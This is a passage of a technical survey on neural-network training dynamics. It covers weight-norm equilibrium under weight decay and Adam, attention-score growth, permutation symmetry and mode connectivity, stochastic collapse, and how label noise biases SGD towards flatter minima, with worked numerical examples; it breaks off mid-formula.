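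A cut in the learning rate disturbs the equilibrium for a long time. In the worked example, a tenfold cut immediately reduces the turn from 0.01 to 0.001 radians. At the new equilibrium, the norm would be 1.8 and the turn 0.0032 radians, but weight decay takes about 115,000 steps to shrink the weights that far. Wan and colleagues saw this delay on ImageNet, where training ended before the turn had recovered from the last two cuts. When they divided the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each cut, the turn immediately reached its predicted value.

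Li and colleagues tested whether the equilibrium also determines what the network does. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST under three schedules, with 500 runs each. The schedules began with different learning rates or weight decays but had the same product of the two, ηλ, from epoch 81. From then on, their average training and test errors were almost identical. Separately, they disturbed image classifiers that had reached equilibrium and found that the recovery time was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). They conjecture that the distribution of a network's outputs settles over this timescale.

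Weights can keep moving a long way while their norm stays constant. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs, the distance between two checkpoints kept increasing with the time between them, and became about as large as the norm of the weights.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the theory to other optimisers by treating training as a random walk. Their predictions matched how fast the weights turned in a residual network and in a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, which they had modified so that each neuron's weights were exactly scale-invariant. Without the modification, the predictions were often still close, but the weights in the residual network's final layer turned more slowly than predicted. No normalisation layer follows that layer, and its gradient had an outward component that partly cancelled the weight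 decay.

They then removed weight decay, held each neuron's norm fixed, and rotated its weights by the predicted equilibrium angle on average. On a standard web-text dataset, GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with either this method or ordinary AdamW. With neither weight decay nor a replacement for it, the loss was 3.21, and a longer run became unstable. This suggests that much of the benefit of weight decay comes from keeping the weights rotating at a suitable rate, although the 0.03 difference in loss is small.

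### Norms under Adam

Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink as the weights grow. In the random-walk model, each step adds a constant amount to the squared norm, so the norm grows as the square root of the number of steps.

| | Plain SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without weight decay | Fourth root of steps | Square root of steps |
| Effective learning rate | η/\|w\|² | η/\|w\| |
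| Equilibrium norm | (ηG²/2λ)^(1/4) | √(ηd/2λ) |
| Turn per step at equilibrium | √(2ηλ) | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) |

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, the AdamW formula gives each weight a typical size of about 0.04, whatever the task. With β₁ = 0.9, the weights turn by about 0.0018 radians per step.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) checked this theory in a language model with 1.2 billion weights. The norms of the attention matrices rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed. In another comparison, doubling the learning rate while halving the weight decay roughly doubled the norms of one layer's query and key matrices, as the formula predicts. The training loss stayed almost the same.

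Wen and colleagues also propose Hyperball, which resets each attention and feed-forward matrix to its initial norm after every step and fixes the relative length of each update. They tested it with Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of a matrix update equal. In 1.2-billion-weight models, Muon with weight decay was about 10% more data-efficient than AdamW at reaching a given loss. With Hyperball, the advantage was 20–30%. Fixing the norm therefore does not impair learning, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because Hyperball also fixes the relative length of updates.

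In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models with very different learning rates and norms but kept the effective learning rate, η/|w|, the same at every step. The average gap between loss curves was below 0.005 in all 26 comparisons. Changing only the random seed in a 124-million-weight model produced gaps of 0.011 to 0.016.

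Scale invariance alone cannot explain this agreement, because transformers are only approximately scale-invariant. Normalisation layers usually include gains, trainable numbers that multiply their outputs. Holding these gains constant made the model more scale-invariant, yet the gap grew from 0.005 to 0.018. Trainable gains may keep the gap smaller by compensating for changes in the weights' scale, but Liu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

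The equilibrium norm also isn't necessarily the best one. The Falcon LLM Team (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, attached a trainable multiplier to each weight matrix so that its scale could differ from the one set by noise and weight decay. The learned scales adapted to the data and performance improved, so the overall scale of these matrices is not a completely free parameter.

### Growth that lowers the loss

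When a classifier already labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs still reduces the cross-entropy loss. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c > 1 multiplies the outputs by c^L, so scaling up the weights also reduces the loss.

The gradient drives this growth directly, without noise. In a model with a single weight w and loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), the loss always falls as w rises. When w is large, the downhill slope is about e^(−w), so after n steps with learning rate η, w is approximately ln(ηn). At η = 0.1, w reaches about 7 after 10,000 steps and 11.5 after a million. The growth never stops, but it becomes much slower than growth as the fourth root of n.

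In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when weight norms keep growing for a long time. They trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, which often produce grokking, a sudden improvement on test examples long after the network has fitted the training set. After the networks fitted the training set, their updates increasingly pointed along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.9 in the output layers. Every step used the full training set, so gradient noise cannot have caused this growth.

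The scores eventually become too large for the computer's arithmetic. The softmax function adds up the exponentials of the scores. In a two-class problem where the correct class's score leads by 17, the smaller exponential is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times the larger one. Adding it changes nothing in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the correct class also becomes zero, even though the true loss could still fall. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

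In their modular-addition experiments, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. This happened later in 64-bit arithmetic, as expected if rounding were responsible. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks that had previously stayed at chance level on test examples now generalised without weight decay, even though their norms kept growing, so large weights did not in themselves prevent generalisation.

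In another experiment, networks generalised without the usual delay when the part of each gradient that pointed along the weights was removed. This suggests that norm growth had been slowing useful learning. Weight decay opposes the same component, though its role in leading networks to a smaller-norm solution after memorisation is a separate question.

This kind of growth has a limit in language modelling, because the same text can have several continuations. If two words follow a phrase with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the average loss is lowest when their scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. Doubling that difference raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.62. Larger outputs can therefore reduce the loss only while the model's predictions are underconfident.

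### Attention scores

Doubling both the query and the key matrix makes every attention score four times as large, whereas doubling one and halving the other is a symmetry that leaves the scores unchanged. Larger scores sharpen the softmax and concentrate attention on fewer tokens, so larger weights can reduce the loss. *QUEST* (2026) argues that this happens whenever attending more strongly to a useful token reduces the loss, and that larger keys then tend to produce larger queries.

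Very large attention scores can destabilise training. This problem had been seen in a vision model with 22 billion weights, and *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced it in small models at high learning rates. The scores grew because the queries and keys became longer, not better aligned. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) reports that the largest singular value of the attention weights grew explosively before its unstable runs failed. Training remained stable when a constraint bounded these singular values, even though the feed-forward weights kept growing.

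The connection with high learning rates suggests a second cause. In the AdamW equilibrium, each matrix's norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so the product of the query and key norms is proportional to η/λ. A learning rate ten times higher could therefore make the scores roughly ten times larger, even if larger scores did not reduce the loss. Measuring how much of the gradient points along the weights, as Prieto and colleagues did, would help separate the two causes.

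Scores don't grow in every kind of training. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights whose largest score was already about 4,800. That score stayed within 1% of its original value under three optimisers, and the norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than pretraining does, so this result is only weak evidence about growth over a full pretraining run.

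Query–key normalisation is one of the two main ways developers control attention scores. It rescales each query and key to a standard length before computing their inner product. This gives the query and key weight matrices a scaling symmetry, so growth in their norms no longer affects the scores. The scores can still rise through growth in the gains, which are learned multipliers applied after the normalisation. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score rose more and more slowly, then levelled off, and attributes this to the gains.

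The other method is clipping, used in the open language model Kimi K2. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes it as shrinking an attention head's query and key weights whenever the head's largest score exceeds a threshold. If the score is 200 and the threshold is 100, multiplying both matrices by about 0.71 halves the score. The paper also reports tests of a similar clip on two low-precision training runs that were about to fail. The clip restored normal training in both, with final losses of about 3.7. Changing only how the softmax handled its maximum score left losses of 6.5 and 8.1.

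However, clipping did not prevent instability at the highest learning rate tested in *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), 0.03. Either query–key normalisation or a learning rate adjusted to limit changes in the attention scores was enough to control the maximum attention score. Clipping acts only after a score has become large, which may be too late when each step is big.

### Output logits

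A language model's output logits can grow by moving further apart, which makes the predictions more confident. They can also all shift by the same amount, which doesn't affect the loss and can happen under Adam.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links very large logits to both sudden loss spikes and slower divergence. The established remedy, z-loss, penalises the squared logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that z-loss doesn't force the logits towards zero. The exponentials of logits 0 and −1,000 sum to almost exactly 1, so the penalty is almost zero.

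A newer method, μ-centering, subtracts the average output weight vector from every output weight vector after each step, which makes the average logit zero for every input. The subtraction moves the weights along an exact symmetry, so it does not change the predictions. It removes any shift shared by all the logits, but the differences between logits can still grow.

### Directed growth and random turning

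The Falcon team describes noise-driven growth as a Brownian-like expansion. Although the steps may be random, the norm grows almost entirely through predictable outward drift. Suppose each step changes each of d weights by an independent random amount of typical size η, as Adam roughly does when noise dominates the gradient. After n steps from a small starting point, the norm is about η√(dn). Random movement inwards and outwards contributes only about η√n, which is a thousandth of the norm when there are a million weights.

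The rest of the norm comes from steps perpendicular to the weights, and in a space with so many dimensions almost every random step is nearly perpendicular. In plain SGD, the gradient for weights just before a normalisation layer is exactly perpendicular to them, so every step lengthens them, whatever its size.

At equilibrium, the weights diffuse in direction, as noise can keep rotating them while their norm hardly changes. These rotations generally change the network's function, so they are not diffusion along the scaling orbit, although some may follow other flat directions. Norm growth that makes a classifier more confident is also directed, but it is ordinary descent and occurs without noise. Growth in attention scores probably comes from a mixture of descent and noise-driven expansion, both of which increase the norm.

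## Can training exchange the roles of interchangeable neurons?

A network with a spare neuron can exchange the roles of two others without raising the loss, but there is little sign that training does this after its earliest stage. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing finished networks, not from following individual neurons through a run. Gradient noise may instead make neurons identical or silent.

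### Why the copies are separate

A network with two ReLU neurons, no biases, incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ computes |x| when w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Neuron 1 responds to positive inputs and neuron 2 to negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 and leaves the function unchanged. Halfway along the straight line between these two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the correct answer is |x| and the squares of the inputs average 1, the mean squared error along this line rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

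The loss rises along curved paths too. For the neurons to exchange roles, w₁ has to go from positive to negative, so it passes through zero. At that point only neuron 2 can respond to the input, and a single ReLU neuron without a bias is zero on one side of the origin, so it can't compute |x|. Rescaling the neurons gives each copy its own flat surface, but the two surfaces never meet.

A 50-layer residual network has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent orderings of its neurons, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022).

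### A path through a spare neuron

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied networks with the fewest neurons that can reach zero loss. They assumed the solution is unique apart from reordering its neurons, so its copies are isolated points. They proved that adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all the copies into a single connected set. Their theorem excludes ReLU, which has extra symmetry, but the same kind of path works in the |x| example. The table gives each neuron's incoming weight followed by its outgoing weight.

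| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with neuron 3 spare | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1. Neuron 3 takes neuron 1's incoming weight | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2. Outgoing weight moves from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3. Neuron 1 takes neuron 2's incoming weight | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4. Outgoing weight moves from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
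| 5. Neuron 2 takes neuron 3's incoming weight | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 6. Outgoing weight moves from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 7. Neuron 3 returns to its starting weights | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The network computes |x| throughout. In the odd-numbered steps, the neuron that changes has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weight doesn't affect the output. In the even-numbered steps, two neurons have the same incoming weight, so the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. The path is about 10.2 units long, although its ends are only 2.8 units apart.

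For a network that needs two neurons and has one spare, Şimşek and colleagues count 12 flat pieces in the connected set. In six of them, one neuron has an outgoing weight of zero. In the other six, two neurons have the same incoming weights.

Trained networks can have spare neurons of this kind. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a 4-neuron network and trained 50 networks with 10 hidden neurons each to reproduce it. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden neurons either duplicated one of the original four or belonged to a group whose outgoing weights added up to zero.

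However, training doesn't necessarily follow the path. Without noise, training stops when it reaches such a set of minima. Gradient noise could move the weights along the path only indirectly, as on the orbit of a continuous symmetry.

Weight decay works against the exchange. In step 2, the outgoing weights of neurons 1 and 3 add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is ½. Decay therefore pulls these weights towards the middle of the step instead of the end. At the midpoint the two neurons are identical, and SGD then gives them identical updates, so it can't separate them.

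### When a run settles on one solution

If a network exchanged the roles of two important neurons partway through training, the straight line between its weights and those of a copy without the exchange would usually pass through higher loss, as in the |x| example. The height of this rise is called the barrier. Two networks with almost no barrier between them are called linearly connected.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with the data in different random orders. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their weights. When they made the copies at the start of training, only those of a small MNIST network were connected. For the larger image classifiers,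 the error midway between the copies was as high as random guessing.

Copies split later in training were connected. On CIFAR-10, this happened when a 20-layer residual network was split after 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, and when a VGG-16 was split after 1.5%. On ImageNet, the split had to come after 20% of training for a 50-layer residual network and 16% for Inception-v3, another image classifier. These figures use test error. With training error, the 50-layer network had to be split later, and the Inception-v3 copies were not connected at any split point in the range tested. Copies split later also had less time to diverge, but this doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results, which were the same when every pair trained for the full number of steps after the split.

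These results suggest that large exchanges are rare after the early part of training. They don't rule out exchanges between nearly identical neurons, or between neurons that contribute little, since neither would create much of a barrier.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive training is without noise. They trained two copies of a network on the same minibatches in the same order, with a single small change to one copy's weights. In a 20-layer residual network, changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier between the copies by the end. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. By the halfway point, only a change of about 10% of the network's initial scale left any barrier.

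In a similar experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed the weights by about 10⁻⁷. A VGG-16 was sensitive to this change until about step 2,500, and a 20-layer residual network until between steps 100 and 500. Frankle and colleagues found a later point, step 2,000, for a similar residual network, perhaps because different data orders keep pushing the copies apart, whereas a single change pushes them only once.

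The early divergence doesn't seem to consist of neurons exchanging roles. When Kwok and colleagues reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, the barriers did not shrink. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed. The researchers' matching method may have missed a better ordering, but they think this is unlikely because the method lowers barriers between networks with different starting weights.

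More training doesn't always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of BERT, an early transformer language model. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some tests of the language model OLMo. The evidence for an early settling point is therefore stronger for image classifiers trained from scratch than for fine-tuned language models.

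### Aligning separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different starting weights usually have a large loss barrier between them. But they may have learned almost the same solution with the neurons in a different order. If so, reordering the neurons in one network should remove the barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three methods. The most practical one reorders the second network's neurons to make its weights as similar as possible to the first's. Finding the best ordering for all the layers together is intractable, so the method improves the ordering of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until the orderings stop changing. It takes seconds to minutes and uses no data.

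Reordering the neurons removed the barrier on MNIST and reduced it by 67% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for very wide residual networks, but it remained at standard width. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to find orderings that connected the networks early in training. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), they succeeded only with networks that used layer normalisation and were 16 or 32 times the usual width, and Jordan and colleagues later extended the method to batch normalisation and to networks without normalisation.

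A barrier that remains after reordering doesn't prove that the networks have learned different solutions, because there are far too many orderings to check them all. But Ainsworth and colleagues did construct artificial solutions that no reordering can connect linearly, so the success of reordering depends partly on which solutions SGD finds, not only on the architecture.

Even when two networks can be aligned, their neurons may correspond only approximately. *C²M³* (2024) reports that aligning several models in a cycle, each to the next, can leave a model in a different low-loss region from the one where it started. If the neurons matched exactly one-to-one, the cycle would bring every neuron back to its original position.

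The alignment results show that different neurons can have similar roles in separate runs, but not that neurons later change roles within a single run.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also make neurons identical or remove them. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of weight settings invariant if SGD can never leave it, whatever the learning rate, minibatch size or choice of minibatches. The settings where two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights form one such set. Every minibatch gives those two neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical.

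Another contains the settings where all of a neuron's weights and its bias are zero, provided that the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are. The neuron then has no incoming signal and no outgoing weight, so its gradient is zero and it stays at zero. Gradient noise can bring the spare neuron in step 1 of the table back into use because its incoming weight isn't zero, even though its outgoing weight is.

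A random start almost never falls exactly in an invariant set, but training may still approach one. Near such a set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average is 1.05, so the average distance over many runs grows. But a step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9 in total, so in a typical run the distance falls to about 0.5% of its initial value after 100 steps.

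Chen, Kunin and colleagues derived the condition for attraction in one dimension from a continuous-time approximation of SGD. Let h be the curvature of the loss at the invariant set, and let the variance of the noise per unit of training time be κθ² at a distance θ from it. The set attracts the weights if

h + κ/2 > 0

and repels them if the sum is negative. The noise strength κ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. If h = −0.1 and κ = 0.3, the sum is 0.05, so the weights collapse even though moving away would lower the loss. Doubling the minibatch size halves κ and makes the sum −0.025, so the weights escape. For several dimensions, they proved a condition that guarantees attraction, but attraction can also occur when it does not hold.

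In a model with one neuron and noisy labels, the condition compares noise with signal. If the activation function has a slope of 1 at zero, the learning rate is η and the label noise has amplitude ζ, the neuron's weights are attracted to zero when

ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²

The right side is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 2, the left side is 0.2, so noise can eliminate a neuron that would otherwise learn a slope of 0.1.

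Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Both networks used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. In many layers, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and similar outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons.

The number of distinct neurons also kept falling after the training loss levelled off at about 10,000 steps, for as long as the learning rate stayed high. Networks that spent longer in this phase had higher test accuracy after the rate was cut. This is one of the clearer cases of late movement with a consistent result, although the test counted neurons as identical if the distance between them was within 10% of their norms.

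Minibatch noise may not be the only cause of near-duplicate and near-silent neurons. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation of gradient descent that ignores this noise. Early in training, neurons turned towards a few shared directions. Those that started closest to one of these directions grew fastest, and as they reduced the loss, they left little gradient for the rest, which stayed small. Comparing learning rates doesn't separate the two explanations, because a higher rate both strengthens the noise and speeds up ordinary learning. Changing only the minibatch size would be a better test.

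Exact duplicate neurons seem to be rare when training has no noise. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained small networks without noise until they converged. Between 10% and 30% of runs ended with exactly duplicated incoming weights when the neurons had no biases, but almost none did when the neurons had biases.

### Flat channels to infinity

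Martinelli and colleagues also found that two neurons can merge and still compute something that one neuron can't. The neurons' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to have reached an ordinary flat minimum.

The two large outgoing weights nearly cancel, and what remains is the small difference between the neurons. Suppose the incoming weights are w + ε and w − ε and the outgoing weights are 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). The pair then computes

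[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε)

where σ is the activation function. As ε shrinks, this approaches xσ′(wx), which is the input multiplied by the slope of the activation function. Such a combination is called a gated linear unit, because the slope controls how much of the input gets through.

For tanh neurons with w = 1 and x = 1, the limit is 0.41997. With ε = 0.1, the outgoing weights are ±5 and the pair outputs 0.42101. With ε = 0.01, they are ±50 and the output is 0.41998. Making the outgoing weights ten times larger reduces the error about a hundredfold but changes the output by only 0.001.

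Martinelli and colleagues showed that the remaining loss is proportional to ε², and the slope along the channel to ε³. The outgoing weights are proportional to 1/ε, so when they grow tenfold, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. If the other weights adjust quickly enough, the outgoing weights should grow only as the fourth root of training time. Even in small networks, with a solver designed to follow noiseless training accurately, 1/ε never rose above a few hundred.

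As the channel becomes flatter along its length, it becomes steeper across its width, where the curvature is proportional to 1/ε². Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so ordinary training gets stuck near the entrance. In a four-weight example, SGD and Adam both found the channel easily but soon stopped making progress. Weight decay also stops the weights from growing once the penalty for larger weights outweighs the small reduction in loss.

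Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks with one to three hidden layers on five kinds of regression task. They counted a network as in a channel if its weight norm exceeded 1,000, two neurons had almost parallel incoming weights, and more than 90% of each update lay within the channel's directions. They report that networks had a substantial probability of reaching a channel in every dataset, and a higher one when the target function was rougher, but they give no overall percentage. Networks in channels had training losses similar to those at ordinary minima.

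Two neurons in a channel do not exchange roles. They make opposite contributions, and swapping them would require reversing two very large outgoing weights. Their movement is also directed and slightly changes the function, so it is slow learning rather than diffusion along a symmetry orbit. Martinelli and colleagues expect similar channels in transformers and other large models but have not yet measured how common they are there.

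## Does gradient noise choose among solutions with equal loss?

Gradient noise can determine which of several equal-loss solutions the weights settle at, but only if the noise persists after they first reach one. In the best-understood case, random errors in the labels cause the noise, which moves the weights towards solutions where the loss curves less steeply. Ordinary minibatch noise disappears when a network fits every training example exactly, so the outcome then depends on the starting weights, weight decay or the step size.

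Where the weights end up matters more on a solution manifold created by surplus parameters than on a symmetry orbit. Points on such a manifold can make different predictions on new inputs, whereas moving to the noise equilibrium on an orbit changes the weights but not the function. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this variation in predictions with a network fitted to seven data points. They launched a simulated particle from one solution in random directions and let gravity and friction bring it to rest at others. The resulting functions all fitted the seven points but differed from one another elsewhere.

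### Why noise moves weights towards wider valleys

Imagine a valley with a straight floor, where the loss is ½h(x)s². Here x is the position along the floor, s is the distance from it, and h(x) is the curvature across the valley. The slope along the valley is

½h′(x)s²

which is zero on the floor. On either side of the floor, going down this slope reduces h, so it leads to a wider part of the valley. Gradient noise makes s fluctuate around zero, but s² cannot average to zero, so the small pushes along the valley add up.

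For label noise, the speed of this movement is easy to calculate. Suppose that each step uses one example, the loss is half the squared error, and training adds either δ or −δ to the label at random. The average of s² settles at ηδ²/2 whatever the curvature, where η is the learning rate. Each step therefore changes x by an average of

−¼η²δ²h′(x)

The fluctuation across the valley settles in about 1/(ηh) steps, while movement along it takes on the order of 1/η² steps. With η = 0.01 and the other quantities near 1, these are about 100 and 10,000 steps. Movement along the valley is slow, but it accumulates because nothing pushes the weights back.

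### Two weights that fit one example

A small model with two weights, u and w, shows how this movement can change predictions. It predicts u²x₁ + w²x₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂. It simplifies a model that Li, Wang and Arora (2021) used in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* to study label noise.

Suppose the only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 2. Every point on the ellipse 2u² + w² = 2 fits it exactly, but for the input (1, 0) the model predicts u², which ranges from 0 to 1 along the ellipse. The curvature perpendicular to the ellipse is 16u² + 4w², which equals 8 + 8u² on the ellipse, so the valley is widest at u = 0.

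If the prediction exceeds the noisy label by e, an SGD step multiplies u by 1 − 4ηe and w by 1 − 2ηe. The ratio u/w² then changes by the factor

(1 − 4ηe) / (1 − 2ηe)² ≈ 1 − 4η²e²

so it shrinks whatever the sign of e. Label noise keeps the average of e² close to δ². Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ instead, which increases u/w² by a fraction of about ηλ. The table shows the effect of each on its own, starting from u² = ½ and w² = 1, with η = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01.

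| Steps | Prediction for (1, 0) with label noise | Prediction for (1, 0) with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.995 |

Label noise leads to a model that uses only x₂, while weight decay leads to one that uses only x₁. Without either, the prediction stays at 0.5. The flattest solution and the one with the smallest weights can therefore be different functions, although in many models they are the same.

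The noise dominates if 4ηδ² is greater than λ, and weight decay dominates if it is smaller. The settings in the table make 4ηδ² equal to λ, so doubling the learning rate would move the weights towards the first function, and halving it would move them towards the second.

### From local to global results

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that label noise drives weights away from most zero-error solutions. The weights stay near a solution only if small movements along the manifold do not change, to first order, the average squared length of the gradient of the network's predictions. When the loss is half the squared error, this average equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at zero error. In the two-weight example, the average is 16u² + 4w².

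The result covers networks of any width, depth and connectivity, as long as the predictions are smooth functions of the weights, the loss is squared error and each step draws new, bounded label noise. But it describes only local movement, over η^−1.6 steps, where η is the learning rate. During those steps, the weights move a distance proportional to η^0.4. At η = 0.01, η^−1.6 is about 1,600 and η^0.4 is about 0.16. The distance shrinks to zero with the learning rate, so the theorem does not establish where the weights eventually go.

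Their experiments showed larger effects. In one, they trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time that scaled as 1/η². In another experiment, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points. Five random starts without label noise gave visibly different curves, while ten starts with label noise all led to simple interpolations of the points.

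This effect requires the valley's width to vary. If only a network's output weights can change, its predictions are linear in those weights. The gradient of each prediction is then the same everywhere in the valley, so label noise has no preferred direction along it.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to large movements. They showed that label noise acts like an extra term in the loss. For small learning rates, this term is

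(ηδ²/4B) × (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

where B is the minibatch size and δ is the standard deviation of the label noise. At larger learning rates, it penalises large eigenvalues more heavily. For an eigenvalue of 1/η, the penalty is 39% higher than this formula gives, and for 1.9/η it is about three times as high. Momentum of 0.9 makes the whole term ten times larger.

Damian and colleagues assumed smooth predictions, a learning rate η below the limit of stability, a starting point close to a zero-error solution, and a gradient that does not become too small relative to the remaining loss. With a fixed minibatch size and noise level, they proved that the weights come close to a point where the loss and the extra term nearly balance, within about η^−2.5 steps for the most favorable losses. The proof does not guarantee that this point is the flattest solution or that the weights stay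 there.

Li and colleagues obtained a more complete description by letting the learning rate η approach zero while the number of steps grows as 1/η². They tracked the point that noiseless training would reach from the current weights. Fluctuation across the manifold doesn't affect this point, so tracking it isolates movement along the manifold. In the two-weight example, the ratio u/w² isolates the same movement.

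Their theorem allows any form of gradient noise. It requires that the minima form a smooth manifold with the same number of curved directions everywhere, and that nearby weights descend to it. Noise along the manifold produces diffusion, while noise across it produces directed motion, and both become noticeable after about 1/η² steps. Label noise has no component along the manifold, so the limiting movement is entirely directed. Under artificial noise of equal strength in every direction, the weights diffuse along the manifold while also drifting systematically toward a smaller sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues.

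This description also gives a case in which the chosen solution generalises better. Li and colleagues studied a linear rule that depends on only κ of d inputs, using a model that represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares. SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate recovers the rule from almost any starting weights, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from very large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, its expected test error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

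### A test on ResNet-18

The largest network in these label-noise experiments is an 18-layer residual network that Damian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. They started training from each of two weight settings that had 100% training accuracy but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from training the network to memorise random labels and then switching to the correct ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%.

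They then trained with labels flipped with probability 0.2, without weight decay or data augmentation. Test accuracy rose from the first starting point to the level that ordinary SGD reaches from random weights, and came within 1% of that level from the second. Higher test accuracy also correlated strongly with a lower sum of Hessian eigenvalues.

The experiment shows that label noise can move a real image classifier out of a poor solution, but the network did not necessarily move between solutions of equal loss. The experiment used cross-entropy, which gives very confident predictions a high loss when labels are flipped. A network that has memorised its labels makes such predictions, so some of the movement must have been ordinary descent towards less confident ones.

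### When the noise dies out

Without label noise, the gradient noise usually fades too quickly to move the weights far along the manifold. In the two-weight example, suppose the weights start slightly off the ellipse, with an error of 1 that shrinks by 12% at each step. The squared errors then sum to only about 4.4, so u/w² falls by about 0.2% in total at η = 0.01. The solution the model reaches therefore depends almost entirely on where it started.

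In linear regression, gradient descent finds the solution nearest its starting point. In the two-weight example, it only comes close. Noiseless training from (2, 1) in infinitesimal steps reaches about (0.88, 0.66), while the nearest solution is about (0.90, 0.62).

In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) found a network for which the nearest-solution rule holds exactly at small learning rates. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and it learns to reproduce a similar "teacher" network. It trains on each example only once, and the examples have random inputs and no label noise. The analysis assumes that the network has a very large number of inputs.

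If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, its zero-error solutions form a continuous family. Let ρ be the matrix of inner products between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors, divided by the number of inputs. The nearest solution depends only on

ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2)

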